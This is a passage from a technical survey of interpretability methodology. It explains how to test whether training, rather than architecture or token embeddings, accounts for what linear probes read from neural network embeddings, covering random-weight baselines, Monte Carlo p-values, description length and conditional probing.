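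The difference from the autoencoder results is smaller than it looks. An autoencoder's latent can score well by responding to one token, which is easy even in a random network. Nalagatla and colleagues searched for something that 50 different words had in common. If the token embeddings were random too, as the description "same architecture, random weights" suggests, that search was almost certain to fail, because each word went in alone with an unrelated random vector and nothing in the network could have connected "dog" with "cat".

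A network with random layers under the trained token embeddings would have been a harder test. In trained Qwen and Gemma, the token embeddings alone were enough to find all 175 concepts. Random layers might preserve much of this information, but they mix the dimensions together, so single dimensions might no longer reveal it. Unlike a linear probe, this method can't undo such mixing. The control therefore supports the claim that training aligns concepts with individual dimensions, but provides little evidence about how much the layers contribute.

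There are also two smaller reasons for caution about the comparison by Nalagatla and colleagues. They used one random draw per model, and the variation between draws in the EEG study suggests trying more. The trained scores are also lower than in their main results for the same models. Gemma, for instance, scored 0.763 in this comparison and 0.877 in the main results. The gap between trained and random networks is still wide for each model.

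### Locating a perturbation in OLMo 3

Several groups have tested whether language models can report on their own internal processing, an ability they call introspection. In one test, researchers alter the embeddings of part of the input and ask the model where the change was. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe at several stages of training, starting from step 0.

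They gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences and added the same vector to the embedding of every word in one of them:

h ← h + α r v

Here v is a direction of length one, r is the typical length of an embedding at that layer, and α is the strength. Half the trials used random directions, and the other half used directions for concepts such as volcanoes. The prompt then asked which sentence had been altered. The researchers took the model's answer to be the digit from 1 to 9 to which it gave the highest probability, so chance accuracy is 11.1%. The probe used the embedding at the last position before the model's answer to predict which sentence had been altered.

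With an injection of strength 4 at layer 0, the probe at layer 24 scored 37.2% on the step-0 network. It scored 11.3% with shuffled labels, so a data leak is unlikely to explain the result. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe scored 98.3%, while the model itself scored 11.1%, which is chance. In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

At a strength of 2, the probe scored 30.5% at step 0, compared with 10.1% for shuffled labels. Rubin and colleagues chose the probe's layer on two sets of trials and tested it on a third, and they chose layer 60 each time. For the 37.2% result, they used layer 24 for the whole comparison, having fixed it after looking at a broader set of results. One therefore can't attribute the gap between the two scores to strength alone, and the 37.2% may understate what a probe could read from the untrained network. The weaker setting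 is still informative because, by their estimate, an earlier experiment in which a different model located 88% of injections used a relative strength of about 2.

Step 0 is a single random initialization, so Rubin and colleagues also built three networks with fresh random weights. They left out the instructions and the question, injected random directions at layer 6, and probed layer 24 at tokens after the list. At a strength of 8, the probe scored 31.5% immediately after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens. Without an injection, it scored 11.5% and 10.9%. When they blocked attention from the altered sentence to later tokens, the trace of the injection disappeared, so attention had carried it to those tokens, even with untrained weights. Without refitting, the probes still scored between 20.6% and 28.9% on new sentences, but they fell to about chance when the researchers removed the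 sentence numbers.

In the same experiment on the pretrained model, the probe scored above chance even with no injection, when there was nothing to find. It gave 77 correct answers out of 540 (14.3%) immediately after the list and 76 (14.1%) after 256 more tokens, where chance would give 60. In permutation tests, the probability of such a result was below 2% in each case. Nobody has explained these scores, and no obvious leak accounts for them, since the researchers had balanced and shuffled the labels before choosing the sentences.

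For this reason, Rubin and colleagues draw no conclusion from this experiment about how pretraining changes the spread of the trace. At a strength of 4, the probe scored 53.0% immediately after the list in the pretrained model and 27.4% in the random networks. An excess of three points could hardly produce that difference. After 256 tokens, the pretrained model's 14.8% was lower than the random networks' 19.1%, but almost the same as its own score with no injection. It would be unwise to draw conclusions from the comparison at 256 tokens. The problem doesn't directly affect the step-0 results, which come from a different experiment with its own shuffled-label control.

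These findings weaken the argument that a model has inspected its own processing when it names the altered sentence. Part of the information it needs reaches the answer position even in a random network, so the task may require much less than explaining a line of reasoning or judging how reliable an answer is. Rubin and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out introspection, and their probe doesn't show which information the model uses when it answers.

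Most of the probe's success came from training. The probe was 26 points above chance at step 0 and 88 points above in the released model. Most of that gain came very early, before the model could answer the question at all. Over the rest of training, the model learned to report a location that a linear probe could already read almost perfectly. The model's own accuracy rose from 11.1% to 89.6%, while the probe's score rose by less than a point.

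## Measuring the gain and testing it

Training raised the accuracy of the probe that located altered sentences in OLMo 3 by about 62 points, far more than random differences in the initial weights could plausibly explain. Most gains are far smaller. To tell whether training produced them, a researcher has to know how much the score varies among untrained networks.

### The Monte Carlo test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a Monte Carlo test, in which random draws take the place of a formula for the distribution of scores. The researcher fixes the inputs, the layer, the probe's settings and the score in advance, and fits the probe on the trained network. The next step is to build B untrained networks, each with its own random weights, run the same inputs through them and fit a fresh probe on each with the same settings and the same split of the data. The p-value is then

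p = (1 + number of untrained scores at or above the trained score) / (B + 1)

If training had no effect on the score, the trained network's score would be one more draw from the distribution that produced the B untrained scores. Each of the B + 1 scores would then be equally likely to be the highest, so the trained network would score highest with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the p-value the formula gives when the trained network scores highest.

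*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving out the two 1s, and so using the plain share of untrained networks that do as well as the trained one, produces too many false positives. With 20 untrained networks and a threshold of 0.05, the null hypothesis is then rejected whenever at most one untrained network does as well. If training does nothing, that happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The error matters most when there are many tests. In the paper's genetics example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them.

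In an invented example, a probe scores 0.86 on a trained network, where chance is 0.50. On 19 untrained networks it scores 0.81 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.015 and a maximum of 0.84. No untrained score reaches 0.86, so p = (1 + 0)/(19 + 1) = 0.05, the lowest value possible with 19 untrained networks. The gain from training is 0.86 − 0.81, or 5 points. The trained network scores 36 points above chance, but the untrained networks already average 31 points above it. Comparing 0.86 only with chance would therefore overstate the effect of training about sevenfold, and reporting only the p-value would hide how small the gain is.

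If the researcher repeats the test at each of 12 layers, one of them may well pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. For 1/(B + 1) to be that small, B, the number of untrained networks, must be at least 239, which means fitting 2,868 probes on them. Comparing each network's best score over the 12 layers needs fewer probes. This is a single test, so 19 untrained networks are enough, but it doesn't show which layers improved. The researcher could also assume that the untrained scores follow a bell curve. The score of 0.86 is 3.3 standard deviations above their average, which gives a p-value of about 0.002 after allowing for the small sample, but 19 scores provide little evidence about whether the curve holds so far from its centre.

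The guarantee holds only if the trained and untrained networks go through the same steps. Tuning the probe on the trained network and reusing those settings on the others gives the trained network an advantage that has nothing to do with training. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that learn to solve differential equations, runs the whole analysis separately on each comparison network. For each equation, it uses five untrained networks and at least 15 trained on other equations, and a result must exceed the 95th percentile of their scores. Five untrained networks alone cannot give a p-value below 1/6. Shuffling a property's values across the points in space and time was too easy a test, because it destroyed their smoothness and every smooth property passed.

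### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The first task is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers trained linear probes on the average of BERT's token vectors at each layer and scored them by ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the fully random networks.

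That result is weaker evidence against BERT than it seems. Each probe had about 900 training sentences for embeddings of 768 numbers, so it could easily overfit, and a better-trained probe might have found a difference. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers, which would be unexpected if training had added nothing.

For parts of speech, the researchers trained a logistic regression at each layer of BERT on 500 sentences of news text. Every layer did much better than always guessing the most frequent tag, but only the middle layers clearly beat random networks, and by a much smaller margin. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers.

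The third experiment repeated a well-known test for "world models", in which a probe predicts the latitude and longitude of named places. The probe was a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its weights small, trained on Pythia-160m's embeddings averaged over the tokens of each name. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. This time the random networks kept the trained token embeddings, and only the layers above them had random weights.

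The token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Names evidently contain a good deal of geographic information, since places in the same region often have similar names and appear in similar texts. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. By that layer, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

The paper takes this as confirmation that the model learns to encode space beyond what its token embeddings hold. The comparison with random layers can't establish that by itself, because a network whose layers passed the token embeddings along unchanged would keep an R² of 0.45 and beat the random networks' 0.38 without computing anything about geography. The last layer also has to improve on the token embeddings. The difference of 25 standard deviations doesn't show how large the gain is either. If the random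 networks' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002, a gain of 0.05 would produce that figure.

### When the test finds no difference

A high p-value can mean that training added nothing, or that the test was too weak to detect the gain. The table gives the chance of reaching p ≤ 0.05 for different average gains, measured in standard deviations of the untrained scores. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that trained networks' scores vary as much between training runs as untrained networks' scores do between random draws.

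| Average gain | 19 untrained networks | Unlimited untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 23% | 26% |
| 2 standard deviations | 56% | 64% |
| 3 standard deviations | 85% | 91% |

In the invented example, where the standard deviation was 1.5 points, the test with 19 networks would miss a true gain of 3 points almost half the time. Adding untrained networks would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only one trained network. A measure more sensitive than accuracy can help, as can more test examples if the small size of the test set causes some of the variation in scores.

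To argue that training made no important difference, the researcher should first decide how large a gain would matter and then show that the data are inconsistent with a gain that large. Suppose the trained network had scored 0.82 instead of 0.86. The estimated gain would be 1 point, but under the same assumptions a 95% interval would run from about −2 to +4 points. If a gain of 3 points would matter, the researcher couldn't rule it out, because it lies within that interval.

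### One training run or several

Strictly speaking, even a clear gain applies only to the network the researcher probed. Training the same architecture from another seed, the number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the data, gives a different network. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish claims about a single trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. To allow claims about the procedure, they trained BERT from 25 seeds and released all the models.

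One of their experiments shows how much the seed can matter. They froze each BERT and trained a small classifier on its embeddings to decide which noun a pronoun refers to. They then measured how strongly the classifier's tendency to link occupations with "he" or "she" correlated with the actual share of men and women in each job. Accuracy was similar for every seed (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher with only one model could have reported either a weak or a strong link. Some of this variation came from training the classifier, but much of it came from BERT's own seed.

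Sellam and colleagues also provide the Multi-Bootstrap, a method that accounts for variation across both seeds and test examples. It randomly resamples the seeds and the test examples, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average difference. After 1,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference has the wrong sign. Ignoring either source of variation can make a result look too certain. When they compared two ways of reducing gender bias, the p-value was 0.132 with both sources included, 0.053 when they resampled only the examples, and 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds.

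For a gain over the untrained network, the natural design pairs each trained network with its own starting weights. If s is the seed, the gain for one run is

g_s = trained score_s − step-0 score_s

and the researcher resamples the pairs together. If training were as likely to lower the score as to raise it, all ten of ten runs would show a gain with probability 1/1,024.

The models needed for this design exist, at least in small sizes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with checkpoints from step 0 onwards. Probe scores for seven properties, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000, with similar curves for different seeds. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs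 had sudden jumps in their training loss and unusual final accuracy on ordinary language tasks, so a study using only one of them would have given a misleading picture of the training procedure.

Only a few companies can afford ten training runs of the largest models, and even one of the BERT runs took four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. A study of a single released model can still report a gain for that model, but it can't show how often the same training would produce that gain.

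### Description length

Accuracy doesn't measure how easily the probe learned its task. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM came close to the trained ones on parts of speech only when the probe had a lot of labelled data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, captures this difference by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings.

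An efficient code uses about −log₂ q bits for a label that it assigns probability q, so it uses one bit when the probability is 1/2 and two when it is 1/4. A good probe gives the correct labels high probabilities, so they take few bits to send. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, and sending its weights would take bits too. In the online code, both sides train the same probe as the labels arrive, so the weights don't have to be sent.

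The sender divides the n examples into blocks ending at positions t₁, t₂, and so on up to t_S = n. For the first block nothing is known, so each of the K possible labels gets probability 1/K and each example costs log₂ K bits. Both sides then train a probe on the first block, starting from the same random numbers so that they get identical weights, and use its probabilities to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. Adding up the costs gives

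L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} Σ_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} log₂ p_i(y_j | h_j)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples, h_j is an embedding and y_j its label.

If binary labels for 800 examples are sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400, a probe might give the correct label a probability of 0.80, then 0.90, then 0.95 in the last three blocks as its training set grows. Encoding the labels would then take 100 + 32 + 30 + 30, or about 192 bits. If the probe learns more slowly on a second set of embeddings and gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95, the labels take 100 + 74 + 83 + 30, or about 286 bits. Both probes end up equally good, so comparing their final scores would show no difference.

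Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained token embeddings but had random weights above them. The table gives codelengths from the online code, in thousands of bits, for the first layer above the token embeddings.

| Property | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Codelength, trained | Codelength, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 |
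| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical link between words | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entity | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 |
| Role in the event (who did what) | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 |
| Same person or thing | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

For parts of speech, the random network's accuracy was 2.1 points lower than the trained network's, and its codelength was 53% longer. Part of the contrast between these figures comes from comparing accuracy in points rather than comparing error rates. The random network mislabeled 4.3% of the words and the trained one 2.2%, so the random network's error rate was almost twice as high.

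The token embeddings alone scored 91.3% and needed 462,000 bits. Random layers account for 4.4 of the 6.5 points of accuracy gained over the token embeddings, or 68%, and for 168,000 of the 270,000 bits saved, or 62%. These two percentages are close, but the gap is wider for roles in an event, where random layers account for 31% of the improvement in accuracy and only 9% of the saving in bits.

Codelength also ranks layers more consistently than accuracy and can reveal memorisation. When Voita and Titov changed the random seed of a part-of-speech probe, the more accurate of ELMo's first two contextual layers was sometimes the first and sometimes the second, but the first always ranked higher by codelength. On the token embeddings, the probe scored 96.3% on a control task with random tags and only 93.7% on real tags, but its memorisation of the random tags showed in the codelength, which was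 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones.

They confirmed most of their results with another code, the variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and then the labels. In one case, though, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the codelength was 56,800 bits for the trained network's second layer and 54,300 for the random network's, even though the trained network was more accurate (92.2% against 90.4%). Training therefore doesn't always shorten the codelength, and codelengths should be compared with those of several untrained networks, just as accuracies should. Codelength can replace accuracy in the Monte Carlo test if one counts the untrained codelengths at or *below* the trained one.

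The size of the data set also matters. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) compared how well ELMo's layers predict parts of speech with different amounts of labelled data. The token embeddings had the shortest codelength with 461 examples but the longest with 474,838, about 76% longer than the first contextual layer's. A small data set could therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong layer, and a comparison between trained and untrained networks could also reverse as the data set grows.

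Their remedy is to set a target loss for the probe in advance and measure how much data the probe needs to reach it. The sample complexity is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε, where L(n) is the average loss of a probe trained on n examples and ε is the highest acceptable loss. At the ε they chose, a probe on the first contextual layer needed about 238,000 examples, and a probe on the token embeddings had not reached the target with all 474,838. When a trained network is compared with an untrained one, the difference in sample complexity is the number of labels that training the network saves. If neither network reaches the target, the researcher learns that the data set is too small to decide between them.

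### What the embedding adds to a baseline

Comparing two separate scores can hide a layer's contribution when the two sets of embeddings contain different information. Token embeddings might predict each word's usual part of speech, while a later layer records only whether a word has an unusual one in its sentence. Since most words have their usual part of speech, the later layer would score worse alone. Subtracting the token embeddings' score from the later layer's would then give a negative gain, even though the later layer supplies information the token embeddings lack.

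Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both at once. They fit one probe on the baseline b joined to the embedding h, and another on the baseline joined to a row of zeros, and take

conditional gain = score([b; h]) − score([b; 0])

This measures what the embedding adds to the baseline, without penalizing it for leaving out information the baseline already provides. When the score is log loss, the result estimates how much a probe of the chosen kind can use the embedding to reduce the uncertainty about the property that remains given the baseline.

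For part of speech in ELMo, the gains over the token embeddings by ordinary subtraction were 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 bits for the second. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the apparent loss between the two layers was of information that the token embeddings had already supplied. In RoBERTa, Hewitt and colleagues found that what the layers add about part of speech lasts much deeper into the network than ordinary subtraction suggested. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern.

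The same method would answer the question that the place names left open. If b is the token embeddings and h is Pythia's last layer, a network that only passed its token embeddings along would show no conditional gain. One could also use an untrained network's embedding as b to measure what training adds. The second probe should then get another untrained network's embedding in place of the zeros, because extra random features can also help a probe.

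A conditional gain still measures how easily a probe can read information, so it can appear even when the embedding contains no new information. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a baseline value O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the label depends only on O². A linear probe can't use O to predict the label, because −1 and 1 call for the same prediction. Adding R = O² as a second input helps the probe, even though O already determines R.

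They also found that probes can show a gain where none exists. They worked with image classifiers and tested whether the signals that direct processing inside the network help predict its mistakes beyond what its confidence in its answer already predicts. To check for false gains, they replaced the real mistakes with random labels whose probabilities depended only on that confidence. Linear probes never showed a gain on these labels, but probes with one hidden layer did in 308 of 600 comparisons.

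The fault was in how the software decided when to stop training the probe. It kept the version with the best accuracy on validation data, while the comparison used log loss. On average, this stopped the baseline probe at round 18 of training, although its log loss would have been best at round 56, so the baseline looked worse than it was. When the researchers chose the version by log loss from the same training runs, false alarms fell from 50 in 120 to none.

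The repaired comparison had the opposite weakness. When Liang and colleagues planted a weak but real signal in two settings, the comparison missed it in all 20 trials in each. Another test refitted the probe many times, reassigning the internal signals among images while preserving their estimated relation to the outputs. It detected the planted signal in 11 trials in one setting and 10 in the other. Planting a signal of known strength is a good precaution before interpreting a null result, and it would work equally well when comparing trained and untrained networks.

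### Whether the test sets are to blame

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, think the fault blamed on accuracy as a measure lies in the data. They examined 17 data sets for ten tasks, including all seven properties in the ELMo table. In many of them, a large share of the test items also appear in the training data, so a probe can answer from memory. By their count, memorisation could solve 98% of the items in one part-of-speech set and 71% in a named-entity set, but only 3% in the set of relations between nouns.

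They removed the items that memorisation could solve and tested simple probes on the rest, using BERT and RoBERTa with both trained and random weights. On the part-of-speech set, a linear probe scored 81.6% on trained BERT and 17.4% on random BERT. For named entities, the scores were 88.0% and 35.8%. They conclude that an ordinary probe can separate trained from random networks once the memorisable items are removed, and that description length may be unnecessary for data sets this large.

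The results show that random networks depend more on memorisation than trained ones do. In 11 of the 17 data sets, removing the memorisable items hurt the random networks more. But the remaining items are by definition those on which memorisation fails, so a network that mainly preserves word identity is almost bound to score low on them. The filtered scores are suitable for claims about how a network uses context, but they overstate the gain on ordinary text, where a word's usual tag is often correct.

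The filter also can't explain why the gaps in the ELMo table were so small. Before any filtering, the linear probe for parts of speech scored about 97% on trained BERT and 62% on random BERT, judging by the percentage drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report. That is a gap of 35 points, compared with about 2 for ELMo. Their random networks also had random token embeddings, whereas the random ELMo kept its trained ones.

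The relations between nouns show this more clearly because that data set contains almost nothing to memorise. Random ELMo scored 6 points below trained ELMo, while random BERT scored below trained BERT by 33 points with a linear probe and 39 with a nonlinear one. The models and probes differ in other ways, but the token embeddings are the most likely reason for most of the difference between ELMo's gap and BERT's.

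Some gaps stayed small even after filtering. On one of the filtered sets, a linear probe predicting whether two words are grammatically linked scored 63.9% with trained RoBERTa and 64.2% with random RoBERTa. A nonlinear probe scored 86.2% and 81.2%, a 5-point gain that the linear probe did not detect.

The case against description length is weaker. Ray Choudhury and Kalra point out that, for a simple probe and a large data set, the number of bits needed to describe the probe depends mainly on how many weights and examples there are, which is the same for trained and random networks. If so, the difference in description length comes from how well the probe fits the labels. That fit would still be worth measuring, because a probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 fits better than one that gives it 0.55, but accuracy counts both as correct.

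## Testing whether the training objective makes the difference

A clear gain over untrained networks shows that training made a property easier to read from the embeddings, but not that this happened because of the network's task. Learning to translate might make tense easier to read because a correct translation depends on tense, but training on almost any text for almost any purpose might do the same. To separate these explanations, researchers compare networks of the same architecture trained on different objectives, or on data in which the property can't help with the task.

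### One architecture, five objectives

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT with five different objectives on the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. The standard objective is to predict hidden words. In three others, the network predicted the hidden token's first character, the remainder after dividing the sum of its character codes by 5, or a number from 0 to 4 that the researchers had assigned at random. The fifth was to spot words that the researchers had moved or replaced.

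They fitted nonlinear probes to the embedding of a special token that represents the whole sentence, using Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best layer for four of the five objectives. The untrained scores come from another group's earlier study, so small differences between them and the other scores mean little.

| Property | Untrained | Random numbers | Character codes | Hidden words | Moved or replaced words |
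|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 63.8 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 87.8 |
| Top-level grammatical pattern | 55.2 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 76.9 | 83.6 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 50.1 | 68.9 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Noun or verb replaced by an unsuitable one | 50.6 | 50.4 | 54.0 | 61.7 | 59.6 |

Training the model to predict hidden words raises the probe's score for tense by 24.7 points over the untrained model. Training it to predict random numbers raises the score by 8.3 points, about a third as much, even though the numbers contain no information about language. In a smaller BERT with four layers, the objective hardly mattered for tense, with the probe scoring 86.4% after training on hidden words and 85.5% after training on random numbers. It isn't clear how random targets can help a probe. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the network learned which words tend to occur together, but training also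 changes the scale of the weights, which can by itself affect a probe's score.

Predicting the character codes is a weak test because the sum depends only on the hidden word, so the best way to predict it is to work out the word. The researchers chose the task for having no obvious connection to language, but it would be surprising if it had taught the network much less than the standard objective. The last two rows of the table do show an effect of the objective. The network trained to spot moved words was the best at detecting swapped ones, and training on random numbers did not improve detection of unsuitable nouns and verbs.

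Changing the training data can have a similarly small effect. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on text with the words shuffled within each sentence, and the networks still did surprisingly well on some probes for syntax.

### Training data in which tense cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, kept the task the same but made the probed property useless for it. The task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another true, makes it false or leaves the question open. From the 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI dataset, they selected the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help the network choose the right answer. They made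 two more control datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random samples of MultiNLI of equal size, in which the property varies.

The experiments used four sentence encoders. One summed the token embeddings, and the other three ran a bidirectional LSTM and took the average of its word vectors, the largest value in each dimension, or the last vector. The token embeddings started as GloVe vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. With the averaged LSTM, a nonlinear probe for tense scored 82.8% when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had varied, against a chance level of 50%. Training on the restricted data did not make the network worse at inference either. It was right on 65.1% of past-tense test pairs, compared with 63.5% for the network trained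 on the random sample.

The table gives the probe's accuracy on the averaged LSTM for all three properties, with token embeddings either pretrained or learned from scratch during the inference training.

| Property | Pretrained, varied | Pretrained, constant | From scratch, varied | From scratch, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
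| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The other encoders gave similar results, with some exceptions. Across all twelve combinations of encoder and property with pretrained embeddings, the probe scored 0.8 points lower on average when the property was constant. It scored lower in ten of the twelve, by at most 2.6 points. A property's usefulness may therefore have raised the scores a little, but it can't account for a lead of 33 points over chance.

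The control probably let some present-tense sentences through, because its rules for selecting past-tense pairs agreed with Conneau and colleagues' tense labels on only 89% of sentences. The rules also ignored every verb except the main one. If tense was still somewhat useful to the networks, the two sets of scores would be more alike than they should be.

The token embeddings are a more likely source of the tense information. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the averaged LSTM on all of MultiNLI, the probe for tense scored 82.5% with pretrained embeddings and 61.4% with embeddings learned from scratch. The probe can't rely on memorised verbs, so it must use something that past-tense verbs have in common. This apparently comes from the GloVe vectors, since the network largely fails to learn it from 390,000 inference pairs. Some of the drop may be because the network trained from scratch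 was worse overall, as its inference accuracy also fell, from 70.1% to 63.3%.

The network with embeddings learned from scratch had completed its training on inference, and only its token embeddings had started out random, so it isn't an untrained baseline. Its score of 61.4% therefore combines any gain from inference training with the tense information that random weights would have passed on anyway. Untrained BERT scored 63.8% on tense, although with a different architecture and probe, so an untrained LSTM might well have matched the trained one. The study shows that a probe can read tense about equally well whether or not tense helps with the task, but without an untrained LSTM it can't show whether learning inference made tense any easier to read.

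### A letter that means nothing

It is hard to guarantee that a property of real sentences is useless for a task, so Ravichander and colleagues also invented a task in which they could control exactly whether a property was useful. The network receives two strings of a's and b's, up to 30 letters long, and must determine whether they begin with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer.

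A bidirectional LSTM learned the task perfectly. A probe on its final vector was 90.3% accurate at detecting whether a string contained a c, compared with 50.2% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers call this incidental encoding, meaning that the embeddings carry a property the task never required. In another version of the task, both strings contained a c whenever they began with the same letter, so the c helped predict the answer. The probe's accuracy rose to 100%. Only about 10 of the probe's roughly 50 points above the baseline therefore depended on the c being useful for the task.

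Incidental encoding happens partly because training changes the weights only to reduce the loss. If a stray letter does not harm the network's answers, training does little to remove it from the embeddings. Ravichander and colleagues tried to remove the stray c by adding a penalty that grew as a second classifier got better at detecting it. At one setting, that classifier was right only 42.7% of the time, but a new probe trained afterwards still detected the letter with 100% accuracy.

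They also varied the size of the LSTM from 10 to 600 units. The smaller networks did the task equally well, but the probe found the letter less often, which suggests that smaller networks keep less information that the task doesn't require. However, a smaller network also gives the probe fewer numbers to work with, and wide encoders do better on probes than narrow ones even without training. Probing an untrained LSTM of each size would show how much of the effect comes from width alone.

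### Language modelling and translation on the same sentences

Researchers also have to rule out differences in the data before claiming that one objective teaches more about a property than another. Zhang and Bowman therefore trained their LSTMs on the same English–German corpus for every objective. Besides translation and language modelling, they included skip-thought, which predicts a neighbouring sentence, and autoencoding, which reproduces the input sentence. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for networks trained on five million sentences. Each result comes from the best layer of the best version for that objective, with all the probe's training data.

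| Objective | Part of speech | Supertag |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 93.8 | 85.4 |
| Autoencoding | 92.1 | 83.7 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 88.6 |
| Language modelling, left to right | 94.7 | 84.0 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 92.2 |
| Language modelling, both directions | 96.6 | 92.6 |

The bidirectional language model scored only 0.6 and 0.4 points higher than the translation model. But its scores after training on one million sentences, 96.4% and 92.5%, were still higher than the translation model's after training on five million. Both of the autoencoder's scores were lower than an untrained network's, so training on text does not always improve them.

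The direction of reading mattered more than the choice between language modelling and translation. A language model that reads only from left to right scored 8.6 points below the bidirectional one on supertags, which often depend on later words. It even scored below the untrained LSTM, which reads in both directions. A researcher who had compared a left-to-right language model with a bidirectional translation encoder would have concluded that translation teaches more syntax.

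Zhang and Bowman point out another difference that remains even when the training data are matched. A language model has a loss at every word, and their probes also predict one label per word. The other encoders are trained less directly, through a decoder that generates a whole sentence. The language model's small advantage might therefore come from having a loss at every word, rather than from language modeling requiring more syntax.

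The type of probe can also change the ranking of objectives. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) compares pretrained image networks on a classification task with very few labelled images. With a linear probe, a network trained on labelled images had an AUC of 0.768, while a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, did not do significantly better than chance. With XGBoost, a nonlinear method that combines many decision trees, the masked autoencoder scored 0.713, higher than the network trained on labelled images. But XGBoost also scored 0.689 on random numbers, so the new ranking is not very convincing.

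### What training strengthens and what it weakens

Probe results can differ between two objectives because one made the property easier to read or because the other made it harder. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) separated these effects by including an untrained network in *What shapes feature representations?* They generated pictures of objects with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and trained two kinds of image network, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify only one of these features. They then used linear probes on the upper layers to test for all three. In the main experiment, the three features varied independently and each had seven classes, so chance accuracy was 14.3%.

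Colour, shape and texture were all readable above chance before training. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. The score for colour was perfect at AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training made the target feature easier to read, unless its score was already at the ceiling. The other two features became harder to read than in the untrained network but stayed above chance.

An untrained LSTM might therefore have scored even higher than the trained LSTM's 90.3% accuracy for the useless letter c, in which case training would have removed some of the information about the letter. Without an untrained network for comparison, one can't tell whether training added a property by accident or had begun to erase it.

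Suppose a probe for shape scores 50% on an untrained network, 90% after training on shape and 30% after training on texture. The scores after training differ by 60 points, but training on shape raised the score by only 40. The other 20 points come from the drop caused by training on texture.

Training doesn't always make a useful property easier to read, either. When shape and colour each predicted the right answer perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and in some layers of AlexNet shape became less readable than before training. When the two features were shape and texture, the networks favoured shape. In both cases, the favoured feature had been easier to read before training.

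Hermann and Lampinen found the same preference in small networks trained on strings of zeros and ones. One feature was easy to read from the input. The other depended on whether two digits differed, so no linear probe on the input could find it. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy one even when it matched only 80%. The difficult feature was then hard to recover from the last hidden layer, even with a nonlinear probe.

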